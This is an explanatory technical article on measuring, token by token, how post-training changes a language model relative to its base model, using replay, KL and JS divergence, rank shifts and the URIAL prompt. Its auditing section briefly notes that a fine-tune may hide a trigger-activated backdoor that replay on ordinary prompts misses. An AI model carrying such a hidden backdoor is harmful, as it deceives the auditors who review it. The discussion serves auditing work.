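# Where in a Response Post-Training Changes a Language Model's Behavior

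## Base models, post-training and what it means to ask where a change occurs

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several, and punctuation marks have their own tokens. Given any text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. To generate text, a program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until it picks a token that marks the end. The program can pick at random in proportion to the probabilities or always take the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

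Developers build a chat assistant in two phases. Pre-training on a very large body of text produces a base model, and post-training turns it into a model that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Researchers who have both models can give them the same text and compare their predictions token by token to find out which parts of a response post-training has changed.

### From base model to assistant

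A base model continues the text it is given in the way such text usually continues. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both name George W. Bush. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling law and some calendar facts about 2009, while Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, adds the dates of Bush's two terms and stops. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) reports that base models also repeat the question, make up further questions, or answer in a form that people find unhelpful.

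Chat models read conversations in a fixed layout, called a chat template, that divides the text into turns. Special tokens, which do not appear in ordinary prose, mark where each turn begins and ends and whether it belongs to the system (the developer's standing instructions), the user or the assistant. The prompt ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the first token the model writes after it is position 1 of the response.

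Post-training usually has three stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of each next token in example responses written by people or other models. Preference training raises the probability of responses that human raters or a judge model rank higher, relative to those they rank lower. It can use a separate reward model that scores responses, or train directly on the ranked pairs, as in direct preference optimization (DPO). Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) raises the probability of answers that the model generated and an automatic checker marked correct.

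Lambert points out that SFT is a per-token update, while training on human preferences tunes whole responses. An SFT example supplies a target for every token of the response. But a checker that marks a mathematics answer correct gives one score to a response of perhaps thousands of tokens, without identifying which ones made the answer correct. We therefore have to measure where the training changes the model's predictions.

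### Replay

Lin and colleagues set the measurement out with Llama-2-7b and its chat version. They gave the chat model a question and recorded its answer, using greedy decoding. Then they fed question and answer to the base model, one position at a time. If the question is $q$ and the answer consists of the tokens $o_1, o_2, \dots$, then at position $t$ both models read

$$x_t = q + (o_1, \dots, o_{t-1})$$

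and each produces its own distribution for the token that comes next. This procedure is replay, also known as teacher forcing.

In the paper's example, the right answer is "Chihuahua", and a response can begin with "Thank you for asking! The" before giving it. At position 1, both models have only the question as context. The chat model opens with "Thank", which a base model rarely favors there. At position 2, both have the question plus "Thank" as context, and almost any language model will then predict "you". When the response reaches the breed name, the base model also ranks "Chihuahua" first, and its predictions for the dog's weight and length mostly match the chat model's too.

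In replay, the base model predicts each token after the assistant's preceding tokens instead of its own. This lets us compare the two models position by position. If they wrote separate answers, the answers would diverge after the first differing token, and position 20 of one would have no counterpart in the other. However, agreement at position 20 means that the base model would continue in the same way after nineteen tokens of assistant prose, which it might never have written unaided. Some of the agreement late in a response is therefore due to the prefix.

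The choice of text matters for the same reason. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, also replays text from the post-trained model, so it measures how much the base model's predictions would have to change to match the post-trained model's. Replaying the base model's own text would measure disagreement on text that the post-trained model might never generate.

The chat template makes it harder to compare both models on the same text, because a base model may not have been trained on the template's special tokens. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small Alibaba model, produces gibberish on chat-formatted prompts. The paper therefore uses plain prompts for the base model and chat-formatted ones for the post-trained model, and acknowledges that this mixes the effect of training with the effect of format. *Base LLMs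 refuse too*, a 2024 LessWrong post, found that the base version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B handled the chat template without difficulty, whereas the base version of Google's Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense.

A large disagreement between the models on the first token of a response may arise partly because the template is unfamiliar to the base model. Running the models with and without the template is a partial remedy, which helps separate behavior that comes from the weights from behavior that the format triggers. *As a Language Model* (2026) does this in its study of how models refer to themselves.

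### What "where" can mean

"Where" most plainly means position in the response, such as the opening, the end, or scattered points in between. It can also mean the kind of token, such as a greeting, a connective, a refusal word, a number or a name. A list of changed words doesn't show where the change occurred, because the same word can be affected in one place and not in another. The Qwen Pilot Team found "the" among the most frequent tokens at positions where the base model and the RLVR model disagreed strongly, yet the two models hardly disagreed at the overwhelming majority of places where "the" occurs. The disagreement depended more on the word's role in the particular argument than on which word it was.

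"Where" can also refer to whose turn a change occurs in, the user's or the assistant's. During SFT, developers usually leave the prompt out of the loss, the quantity that training reduces, so the model isn't directly trained to predict what users write. Lambert calls this prompt masking. But the same weights produce the predictions in both turns, so training on responses alone can still change the model's predictions of the user's words. Replay works on the user's turn as well as the assistant's, although most of the measurements start at the first token of the response.

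Finally, a change can be located by layer of the network. A transformer, the standard design for language models, passes a vector for each position through a stack of layers. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds to it, and the running sum is called the residual stream. The model produces the next-token distribution only after the last layer, so two models can have the same output and still differ in their intermediate vectors.

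Looking for the effects of training in a model's layers can give different results from looking in its text. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied successive checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model on addition problems. Simple classifiers trained on the internal vectors recovered the carried digits about as well from the SFT checkpoint as from the final RLVR checkpoint, across the layers. Dalton then gave each checkpoint's written reasoning to the others before asking for an answer. Reasoning from the RLVR checkpoint led all of them to more correct answers than reasoning from the SFT or DPO checkpoint did.

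### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Much of the interest in these measurements goes back to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) proposed. It holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pre-training, and that alignment, roughly what others call post-training, then teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can continue text in the manner of a forum quarrel, an exam paper or a patient expert, and on this view alignment mostly teaches it to write like the expert. If so, a rather small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

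Zhou and colleagues tested the corollary by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompt-response pairs, with no preference training. Of the pairs, 750 came from community forums and 250 were written by hand or chosen from an existing collection. Human judges compared the model's answers with those of other models on 300 new prompts. They rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and generally preferred them to those of a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples.

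This evidence is indirect, as Lin and colleagues noted when they turned to replay. The judges saw only finished answers, so their verdicts show that a thousand good examples can produce answers people like, but not what those examples did to the model's predictions.

If the hypothesis is right, a replay should show the two models agreeing at most positions. Where they disagree, the token should belong to the manner of the reply, such as a greeting, a list marker, a disclaimer or an offer of further help. Disagreement should be most frequent at the start, because the first few tokens settle the format and the base model can then infer the format from them. Names, numbers and steps of an argument should already be the base model's top choices, and frequent disagreement on those would be evidence against the hypothesis. Lin and colleagues reported much of this pattern in chat models from 2023,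 but work on reasoning models has since complicated it.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) objects that the hypothesis does not precisely define "knowledge", "capabilities" or "subdistribution of formats", and that its supporters have argued from different facts: that few examples suffice, that few parameters need to change, or that a good prompt alone is enough. Replay adds another kind of evidence, the number of positions where the model's predictions change. None of these facts implies the others. For example, training on a thousand examples could in principle shift predictions at every position.

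Lambert goes further and calls the hypothesis wrong. He argues that it fitted the chat tuning of its day, when a few thousand examples could change a model's scores on conversational tests, but fails as reinforcement learning takes a larger share of training compute. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, the model that made RLVR famous, used 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used for pre-training. Lambert expects the share to keep growing.

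However we define a changed position, a change at only a few positions need not be superficial. Replacing "Sure" with "Sorry" at the start of a reply changes a single token at first, but the reply then goes on to refuse the request instead of answering it.

### Why an auditor would want to know

Suppose someone has to judge a fine-tuned model before others use it, and also has the model it was tuned from. If training changed only a few positions, the reviewer might be able to check them quickly by running both models over many responses, ranking the positions by how much the models disagree, and reading the ones at the top. For one RLVR recipe, the Qwen Pilot Team found near-zero disagreement at more than 98% of positions on competition mathematics. At that rate, the reviewer would have fewer than 20 positions to read in a 1,000-token response.

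The team also found that inserting a small fraction of the RLVR model's tokens into the base model's text recovers the gain in accuracy. An average over the whole response would hide the effect of these few tokens. Replay also shows disagreement only on the text that the auditor thought to replay. If a fine-tune contains a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, responses to ordinary prompts may give no sign of it.

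Comparing a chat model with its base model also guards against crediting post-training with too much. *Base LLMs refuse too* tried 100 harmful requests on three base models, which refused 48% of them on average, against 90% for their chat versions. Someone who looked only at the chat models would have attributed all of the refusals to safety training. Many researchers, including those who ran the test, had assumed that models learn to refuse such requests only in fine-tuning. The post cites the result as a reason to examine more systematically what fine-tuning does.

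### Base models that have already seen chat

Those refusals raise a question about what counts as a base model. *Position* (2025) defines base models as those with pre-training and no post-training, and counts mid-training as part of pre-training. Mid-training is a late stage that uses a smaller, better selected body of text, which can now include a good deal of conversation.

The best-documented case is Olmo 3, a family of models for which the Allen Institute for AI published the data and checkpoints from every stage. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) list the contents of the 100 billion tokens used in mid-training. About 6% was instruction data, and about 8% was step-by-step "thinking" traces, mostly generated by other models. They included both to prepare the model for post-training, and the mixture with this material scored higher than one without it on every group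 of base-model tests.

The final base model's training data included many instructions and replies, with blank lines between the turns, but left out the chat format's special tokens. In a trial that included these tokens, the model put them into its answers, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49 to 0, largely because the scoring program could no longer find the answer. A replay that uses the full chat template therefore gives the final base model familiar content along with special tokens that were not in its training data.

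Other developers disclose less. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that all Qwen2.5 base models work as chat models even without a template, and suggests that they were pre-trained on questions joined to answers. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that nobody can rule out that recent base models were trained on the output of other language models. The practice is also growing. According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), leading coding models are now mid-trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of long documents and records of models working as agents.

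Contamination does not explain every refusal. LLaMA 1 7B, whose pre-training data predates ChatGPT, still refused about half of the harmful requests in the LessWrong test. Its refusals were blunt and often took the form of a claim not to understand.

A small difference between a recent base model and its chat version could therefore mean either that post-training changed little or that mid-training had already made the change. Researchers can check this for Olmo 3 by running the same text through the checkpoint from before mid-training, but for most other models that checkpoint is not public. Someone auditing a fine-tuned model has an easier task. They want to know what the latest training added, so the right reference is the model it started from, regardless of that model's earlier training data.

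## Computing the divergence at each position

Replay produces two next-token distributions at every position of a response, and each may cover a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. To draw a curve or rank the positions, we need to reduce each pair of distributions to one number. The usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If $P_t$ is the post-trained model's distribution at position $t$ and $Q_t$ is the base model's, then

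$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_t \,\|\, Q_t) = \sum_{v} P_t(v)\,\log\frac{P_t(v)}{Q_t(v)}$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The logarithm is positive for a token that post-training made more probable and negative for one it made less probable. The formula averages these logarithms, weighting each token by the probability that the post-trained model gives it. The result is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a change in probability by a factor of about 2.7.

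Suppose that only three tokens can open a response:

| First token | Post-trained model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| "Sure" | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| "The" | 0.01 | 0.60 |

"I" contributes $0.98 \times \log(0.98/0.10)$, or about 2.24 nats. "Sure" and "The" contribute only −0.03 and −0.04, because the post-trained model assigns them very little probability. The divergence at position 1 is therefore about 2.16 nats.

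The response opens with "I", and both models take it as input to predict the token at position 2. Suppose the post-trained model gives the three candidates there probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the base model gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The KL divergence is then 0.027 nats, about one-eightieth of its value at the first token.

### Adding up the positions

A model's probability for a whole response is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, including the marker that ends the response. The log ratio of the two models' probabilities for a response is therefore the sum of the log ratios at its positions. If we average over responses $y$ that the post-trained model writes to a prompt $x$, we get the chain rule:

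$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\left[\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, Q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before position $t$. The left side is the divergence between the models' distributions over entire responses. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that nobody can compute it directly, because there are infinitely many possible responses. The right side needs only sampled responses and the per-position formula.

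The chain rule lets us assign each position a share of the divergence. On the path that begins with "I", the two positions add up to 2.19 nats, about 99% of which is at the first token. Other paths are weighted by how often the post-trained model produces them. Any divergence after "Sure" or "The" adds little to the total, because each of those openings has a weight of 0.01.

### Whose text, in what format

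The chain rule applies only if the text is sampled from the first model in the formula. Suppose we compute $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_t \| Q_t)$ on responses sampled from the base model. Six in ten of those responses begin with "The", so the second point on the curve would mostly show how the models differ after an opening that the post-trained model uses 1% of the time. Each value is correct for its own context, but their sum is not the divergence between the two models' responses. For text from the base model, the chain rule applies to $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q_t \| P_t)$ instead.

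On a fixed text from elsewhere, such as a reference answer written by a person, the per-position divergences don't sum to an estimate of the divergence between the models' full response distributions in either direction. Such a text is still useful for comparing several fine-tunes on the same contexts, but we can't read the first token's share of the sum as its share of what training changed.

"Sampled" text must also be drawn at random from the distribution in the formula. The greedy text that Lin and colleagues replayed is a single path, not a random draw. Sampling at a temperature below 1, which favors probable tokens, or with a cut-off for improbable ones draws from a different distribution. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, generated their text at temperature 1 with no cut-off so that the probabilities would be directly comparable.

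Weighting each token by the ratio of the two models' probabilities for it doesn't correct for replaying text from the wrong model. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this ratio corrects the distribution at a given prefix but not how often the model reaches that prefix. Reweighting whole responses would work in principle, but sampling new text from the right model takes far less compute. In *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated how many responses reweighting would need for a 7-billion-parameter model and a copy of it with random noise added to the weights, with responses of up to 16,384 tokens. Even at the smallest noise level they tried, it would take about $10^{27}$ responses to obtain the equivalent of one response sampled from the right model.

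A chat template unfamiliar to the base model can also inflate the divergence, most of all at position 1. We can measure this effect by giving the base model the same question with and without the template and computing the divergence between the two resulting distributions. The divergence can also be inflated at the last position, because a chat model ends its turn with a special token that the base model may not have learned to predict.

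### Direction, symmetry and a ceiling

KL divergence depends on which model comes first. In the example, it is 2.16 nats with the post-trained model first and 3.25 nats with the base model first. Most of the 3.25 comes from "The", whose probability fell from 0.60 to 0.01. Putting the post-trained model first gives a large divergence where training promoted a token to which the base model gave low probability. If the aim is to find what a model no longer does, the base model should come first, because the divergence is then large where training suppressed a token the base model was likely to produce.

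Averaging the two directions gives a symmetric KL divergence. The other common symmetric measure is the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares each model with the midpoint between them:

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P_t, Q_t) = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_t \,\|\, M_t) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q_t \,\|\, M_t), \qquad M_t = \tfrac12 (P_t + Q_t)$$

For the two positions in the example, the measures give these values in nats:

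| Measure | Position 1 | Position 2 | Share at position 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, post-trained to base | 2.16 | 0.027 | 98.8% |
| KL, base to post-trained | 3.25 | 0.029 | 99.1% |
| Mean of both directions | 2.71 | 0.028 | 99.0% |
| JS | 0.48 | 0.007 | 98.6% |

They agree closely here, but they differ much more when the base model gives a token almost no probability. JS cannot exceed $\log 2$, about 0.69. If the base model gave "I" a probability of one in a million and divided the rest between "Sure" and "The" as before, KL from post-trained to base would rise from 2.16 to about 13.4 nats, while JS would rise only from 0.48 to 0.64.

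The Qwen Pilot Team chose JS for *Sparse but Critical* partly because this ceiling prevents a few extreme positions from dominating an average. They also wanted a symmetric measure that stays finite when one model gives a token zero probability. However, JS has no chain rule, so its per-position values don't generally add up to the divergence between whole responses. That divergence also stays below 0.69, while the per-position values can sum to far more over a thousand tokens. JS is therefore good for finding and ranking changed positions, but KL is the right measure for calculating shares of a total.

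### All tokens, some tokens or one

At four bytes per probability, storing the full distribution over a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens takes 0.6 megabytes per position, or 600 megabytes per model for a response of 1,000 tokens. Researchers therefore sometimes work with less than the full distribution.

One way is top-p truncation, which keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, then rescales them to add up to 1. Programs often sample from such truncated distributions, and the Qwen Pilot Team computed most of its divergences on them so that the comparison would reflect what the models would generate. But truncation can change the result a lot. With $p = 0.95$, the post-trained model in our example keeps only "I", and the base model keeps all three tokens. JS rises from 0.48 to 0.53, and KL from base to post-trained becomes infinite. With $p =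 0.8$, the base model keeps only "The" and "Sure". The models then have no token in common, so KL is infinite in both directions and JS reaches its maximum.

Truncation can also erase a difference. If one model gives a token a probability of 0.999 and the other gives it 0.96, a cut-off of 0.95 leaves both with only that token, and the divergence is zero. The Qwen Pilot Team found near-zero divergence at most positions, and this held when the team repeated the measurement with other cut-offs and with estimates of the full distributions, so truncation alone does not seem to explain the result.

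The method that needs the least compute takes the log ratio of only the token that appears in the text, $\log P_t(y_t) - \log Q_t(y_t)$. Averaging this over many samples from the post-trained model gives the correct KL divergence, but a single draw is a nearly useless estimate of the divergence at one position. At position 2 of the example, the true value is 0.027, but one draw gives 0.154, −0.405 or 0, depending on the token. We would need almost 7,000 draws there to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the true value.

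A popular variant adds $Q_t(y_t)/P_t(y_t) - 1$ to the log ratio, which prevents negative estimates. At position 1, the variant gives 1.4 when the post-trained model picks "I" and about 55 when it picks "The", which happens one time in a hundred. The average is still 2.16, but it depends heavily on rare draws.

Amini and colleagues measured the effect of these choices by tuning a small model, GPT-2, to write positive film reviews and comparing it with the original model. They used 512 prompts and 4,000 continuations for each. Plain log ratios gave an average divergence of 6.76 nats per response, with a standard deviation of 0.16 when they used one continuation per prompt. Computing the exact KL at each position along the same continuations gave the same average with a standard deviation of 0.11. The variant that is never negative gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. They attribute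 its error to numerical instability and its spread to rare continuations to which the original model assigned much higher probability than the tuned model did.

The exact method adds little work, since a model computes its whole distribution at each position anyway. When we have both models' weights, there is little reason to use another method for a position-by-position profile. If a provider returns probabilities for only some tokens, we can keep the tokens for which we have both models' values and combine the rest into one "other" entry. Combining tokens never raises the KL divergence, so the result is a lower bound. In the example, merging "Sure" and "The" lowers the first-position value by only about 0.001 nats.

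### What an average curve can hide

A published profile is usually an average over many responses of different lengths. Suppose 90 of 100 responses stop after 50 tokens and have a divergence of 0.01 nats at every position, while the other ten run to 500 tokens and have 0.05 nats throughout. The average is 0.014 nats up to position 50 and jumps to 0.05 at position 51 because the short responses have dropped out, even though the divergence is constant within each response. A curve over absolute positions should therefore be reported with the number of responses that remain at each position.

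The alternative is to divide each position by the length of its response. In *Think Outside the Policy*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared training methods on mathematics problems. They argue that absolute positions can mislead when solutions vary in length, so they sort the positions of each solution into 100 bins instead. This lines up the ends of responses and shows changes in how models finish an answer, but it hides detail at the beginning. In a response of 2,000 tokens, the first bin holds 20 positions, so a first-token divergence of 2.16 nats followed by nineteen values of 0.01 averages 0.12.

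The right axis depends on the question. We need absolute positions to find out whether safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens, but normalized positions are better for checking whether reinforcement learning changes the way long solutions end. Plotting both takes little extra work.

Neither axis solves the third problem, which is that peaks in different places average out. Suppose a thousand responses of 200 tokens each have a single peak of 2 nats at a random position and no divergence anywhere else. The average curve is flat at about 0.01 nats, just as it would be if the models diverged by 0.01 nats at every position, so we can't tell from it whether the divergence is concentrated in a few tokens. The Qwen Pilot Team's RLVR profiles have a smooth average, high at the start and slightly raised at the end, but individual responses have large divergences scattered throughout. Plotting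 the median and upper percentiles along with the mean shows this concentration, as does reporting the share of the total divergence that falls on the top 1% of positions.

### The noise floor

Running the same model on the same text twice can give different distributions. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions affects the sum. The Thinking Machines Lab post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example: $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. When a graphics processor (GPU) multiplies matrices, the order of additions depends partly on batch size, the number of texts processed together. The same text can therefore produce slightly different probabilities on a busy server and on an idle one.

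The number format determines how much rounding there is. Most models now run in BF16, a coarse 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. In FP16, another 16-bit format, the next number is about 1.001, but its range is smaller. *Relax* (2026) compared the log-probabilities that a training program and a text-generating program computed for the same Qwen3-4B model. The average absolute difference was 0.0122 in BF16 and 0.0016 in FP16.

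In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models in twelve setups that differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. At one position they report, a model running in BF16 gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another, so greedy decoding picks "know" in the first run and "have" in the second. The KL divergence between the reported distributions is only about 0.002 nats. Running the models in FP32, a 32-bit format, removed nearly all of the variation between setups.

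Such flips are common. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran models in BF16 and FP16 on identical hardware. Between 49% and 100% of the greedy responses differed, depending on the model and the test, and the flips happened mostly where the top two tokens were almost tied. This is a strong argument for replay. If we let two models write freely and compared their texts, about half or more of the responses would differ even if training had changed nothing. In replay, a flip doesn't affect later positions, because both models go on reading the same text.

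Du and colleagues put the typical disturbance of a logit, the raw score that a model turns into a probability, at about 0.026. For small disturbances the KL divergence is roughly half their variance, so this would produce about 0.0003 nats per position. Yu and colleagues measured something similar directly. They studied a training method in which one program generates a model's responses and another updates its weights, and they wanted to know how far apart the two programs' distributions were. Their figures for 7-billion-parameter models give a sense of scale:

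| Comparison | Nats per token |
|---|---|
| Same weights, two standard BF16 programs | 0.0008 |
| Weights up to eight training updates apart | 0.0028 |
| A model and its own reinforcement-learning fine-tune | 0.0965 |
| Same weights, one copy storing numbers in 8 or 4 bits at every layer | 0.56–0.68 |

The average effect of that fine-tune is over a hundred times the noise with ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, but with aggressive compression the noise is about six times the effect. Nearly all of the compression error came from the first layer's cache, where the model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens. With one 8-bit method, keeping only that part in 16 bits reduced the divergence from 0.52 to 0.0037. Llama-3.2-3B was much less sensitive, with a divergence of about 0.01 when every layer was in 8 bits. We therefore have to measure the noise floor for each model, because we can't guess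 it from the number of bits.

These are averages over many tokens, and single positions can be noisier, as "know" and "have" show. The floor matters most for claims about positions that hardly changed. A divergence of 2 nats is far above it, but rounding errors mostly determine how positions around 0.001 nats rank.

To measure the noise floor, the second run has to differ from the first in something that also varies in the real comparison, such as the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab found that the same inputs in the same batch give exactly the same output every time, and Du and colleagues also got identical repeats within one number format. Running a model twice under identical conditions will therefore show no noise, even if the real comparison has some. The noise can also be removed altogether. Zhang, Ding and colleagues report that the KL divergence between a training program and a generating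 program fell to zero after they replaced the usual GPU routines with specially written ones. For most replays, it's enough to run both models in the same program with the same settings.

### A procedure

1. Sample several responses per prompt from the post-trained model, at temperature 1 and without truncation. Save the token numbers as well as the text, because splitting the text into tokens again can give a different result.
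2. Feed each prompt and its saved response to both models in the same program, number format and batch size. Run the base model once with the chat template and once with a plain prompt. Check that both models use the same number for the same token.
3. At each position, convert the logits to log-probabilities in 32-bit arithmetic and compute KL in both directions and JS over the full vocabulary. Keep these three numbers and discard the distributions. The output at one token is the prediction for the next, so an error of one place is easy to make.
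4. Add up the KL from post-trained to base over each response and average over the responses. Then do the same with the log ratios of the sampled tokens. By the chain rule the two averages should agree within sampling error. If they don't, look for misaligned positions or a sampling setting other than the one in step 1.
5. Run the post-trained model again on the same tokens with a different batch size, and compute its divergence from its own first run. Treat anything below the 99th percentile of these values as noise.
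6. Plot the first 50 positions by absolute position, with the number of responses at each, and the whole response by normalized position. Show the median and the 95th percentile as well as the mean.
7. Sort all positions by divergence and read the top few hundred in context.

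## Rank shifts and the kinds of token that change

A KL divergence shows how strongly two models disagree at a position, but not which token changed. In their 2023 comparison of chat and base models, Lin and colleagues therefore paired it with a simpler measure, the rank that the base model gave each token the chat model chose. Several teams, including Huang and colleagues, have since reused the method, and people often cite its results as evidence that post-training mostly changes style.

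### From a greedy answer to three classes

We run the base model on the chat model's greedy answer and, at each position, sort the vocabulary from most to least probable under the base model. The base rank is the place of the chat model's token in that list. A position is unshifted if the base rank is 1, marginal if it is 2 or 3, and shifted if it is greater than 3. Lin and colleagues reason that a base model is still likely to sample its second or third most probable token, but rather unlikely to sample anything further down the list.

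One of their examples asks who created Superman. The chat model names Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster and goes on to describe them as "two American comic book". These are the two models' top candidates for the next token:

| Next token | Chat model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| "artists" | 48.35% | 13.19% |
| "writers" | 45.42% | 58.21% |
| "cre" (as in "creators") | 3.29% | 16.42% |
| "authors" | 2.77% | 5.95% |

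The chat model writes "artists", which is third in the base model's list, so the position is marginal.

### The results from 2023

Lin and colleagues ran the comparison on 1,000 prompts, of which 800 were ordinary requests and 200 were harmful ones meant to provoke unsafe answers. For Llama-2-7b and its chat version, 77.7% of positions were unshifted and 14.5% were marginal, so the chat model's token was among the base model's top three at 92.2% of positions. The other 7.8% were shifted, or about 23 positions in a 300-token answer. The team also examined Vicuna-7b-v1.5, which comes from Llama-2, and Mistral's 7B instruct model, both made by SFT. They put the shifted share across the three pairs at 5% to 7%, although their conclusion gives 5% to 8%, which fits the Llama-2 figure better.

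Many of the shifted tokens are polite openings, such as "Thank", "Hello" or "Great" (as in "Great question"). Some introduce lists, such as "Here" or the number 1. Others belong to warnings and refusals, such as "However", "cannot" and "sorry". "Rem", the first piece of "Remember", begins a closing reminder. The names and figures that answered the question were mostly at unshifted positions.

The models also disagreed less as the answers went on. The average KL divergence fell, and the base model's average probability for the chat model's token rose to nearly 1. The average base rank dropped below 5 soon after the fifth token. That is low, because even one token at rank 2,000 and 499 tokens at rank 1 would average about 5.

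*What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) interprets this decline as longer context making up for the base model's lack of tuning. But part of the decline may be unrelated to tuning, because the next token is easier for any language model to predict once a list has a format and the main names have appeared. Plotting the base model's entropy by position next to the other curves would help separate the two effects.

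Two design choices probably raised the amount of safety wording among the shifted tokens. A fifth of the prompts were harmful requests, a much larger share than most chat services would receive. The two models also received different prompts. In the Superman example, the chat model's prompt included Meta's standing instructions to avoid harmful, unethical or dangerous content, while the base model's prompt had only the question under a plain heading. Some of the shifts toward "cannot" and "sorry" may therefore come from the instructions rather than the weights. Running the chat model without those instructions would show how many.

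### URIAL: copying the style without training

If a chat model differs from its base model mainly in manner, the base model should be able to learn that manner from a few examples. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL ("Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context ALignment"), a fixed text of 1,011 tokens placed before the user's question. It gives instructions to be helpful, honest and safe, then three questions with answers. One asks how to torture a friend who stole money, one how a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and one what the common types of renewable energy are. Every answer opens with a greeting. The first answer declines and suggests talking to someone, while the other two give numbered lists and invite further questions. The base model then continues the pattern by answering the user's question.

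GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. The averages were:

| Base model | With URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7b | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70b | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Llama-2-7b scored 2.90 without examples and 3.18 with examples in a plain style, so the styling accounted for most of the gain. People who compared 100 pairs of answers from the two stronger models called about three quarters ties. In the rest, they preferred URIAL about twice as often as the tuned model. Lin and colleagues still advise against replacing training with URIAL everywhere, and name coding, mathematics and interactive agents as tasks that may need training.

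The result has held up less well on newer models. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tried URIAL on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores out of 10:

| Model | Base model with URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.11 | 7.20 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 6.67 | 6.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.13 | 8.00 |
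| Llama-3-70B | 6.40 | 8.74 |
| GPT-4 | 6.50 | 8.99 |

The gap is small for the first two base models, which Lin and colleagues had used, and around two points for the other three. Much of the larger gap comes from the second turn. The GPT-4 base model scored 7.96 on the first turn and 5.04 on the second, where the tuned GPT-4 scored 9.03. URIAL's examples contain only single questions, and rewriting them as two-turn conversations raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44, compared with 7.73 for the tuned version.

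Adding more examples to the prompt raised the first-turn score at first, but the score levelled off after 10 to 30 examples. Fine-tuning on the same collection kept improving the models as the number of examples grew to the full 4,000, and nearly closed the gap.

Zhao and colleagues also checked whether the examples work through style alone. With the three URIAL examples, Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.95 on the first turn. When they paired each answer with the wrong question, the score fell to 5.69, below the 6.25 the model reached with no examples. With the three answers and no questions, it scored 6.83. A base model can evidently pick up the style of an answer without seeing the question, but examples in the right style lower the score if their answers don't match their questions.

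*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* compares prompts and training by how many bits of prompt, data or extra weights must be added to a model for it to reach a given score on a task. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance. But models that had only been pre-trained needed additions of megabytes to gigabytes to reach their highest scores, while post-trained models reached the same level with far smaller ones. These results suggest that URIAL's prompt, which is a few kilobytes long, should recover part of what post-training provides, and that recovering the rest would take a much larger addition.

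### Where rank and KL disagree

The three classes depend only on the tokens' rank order, not their probabilities. In the earlier example with three possible opening tokens, "I" has a base rank of 3 and so counts as only marginal, although the divergence at that position is 2.16 nats.

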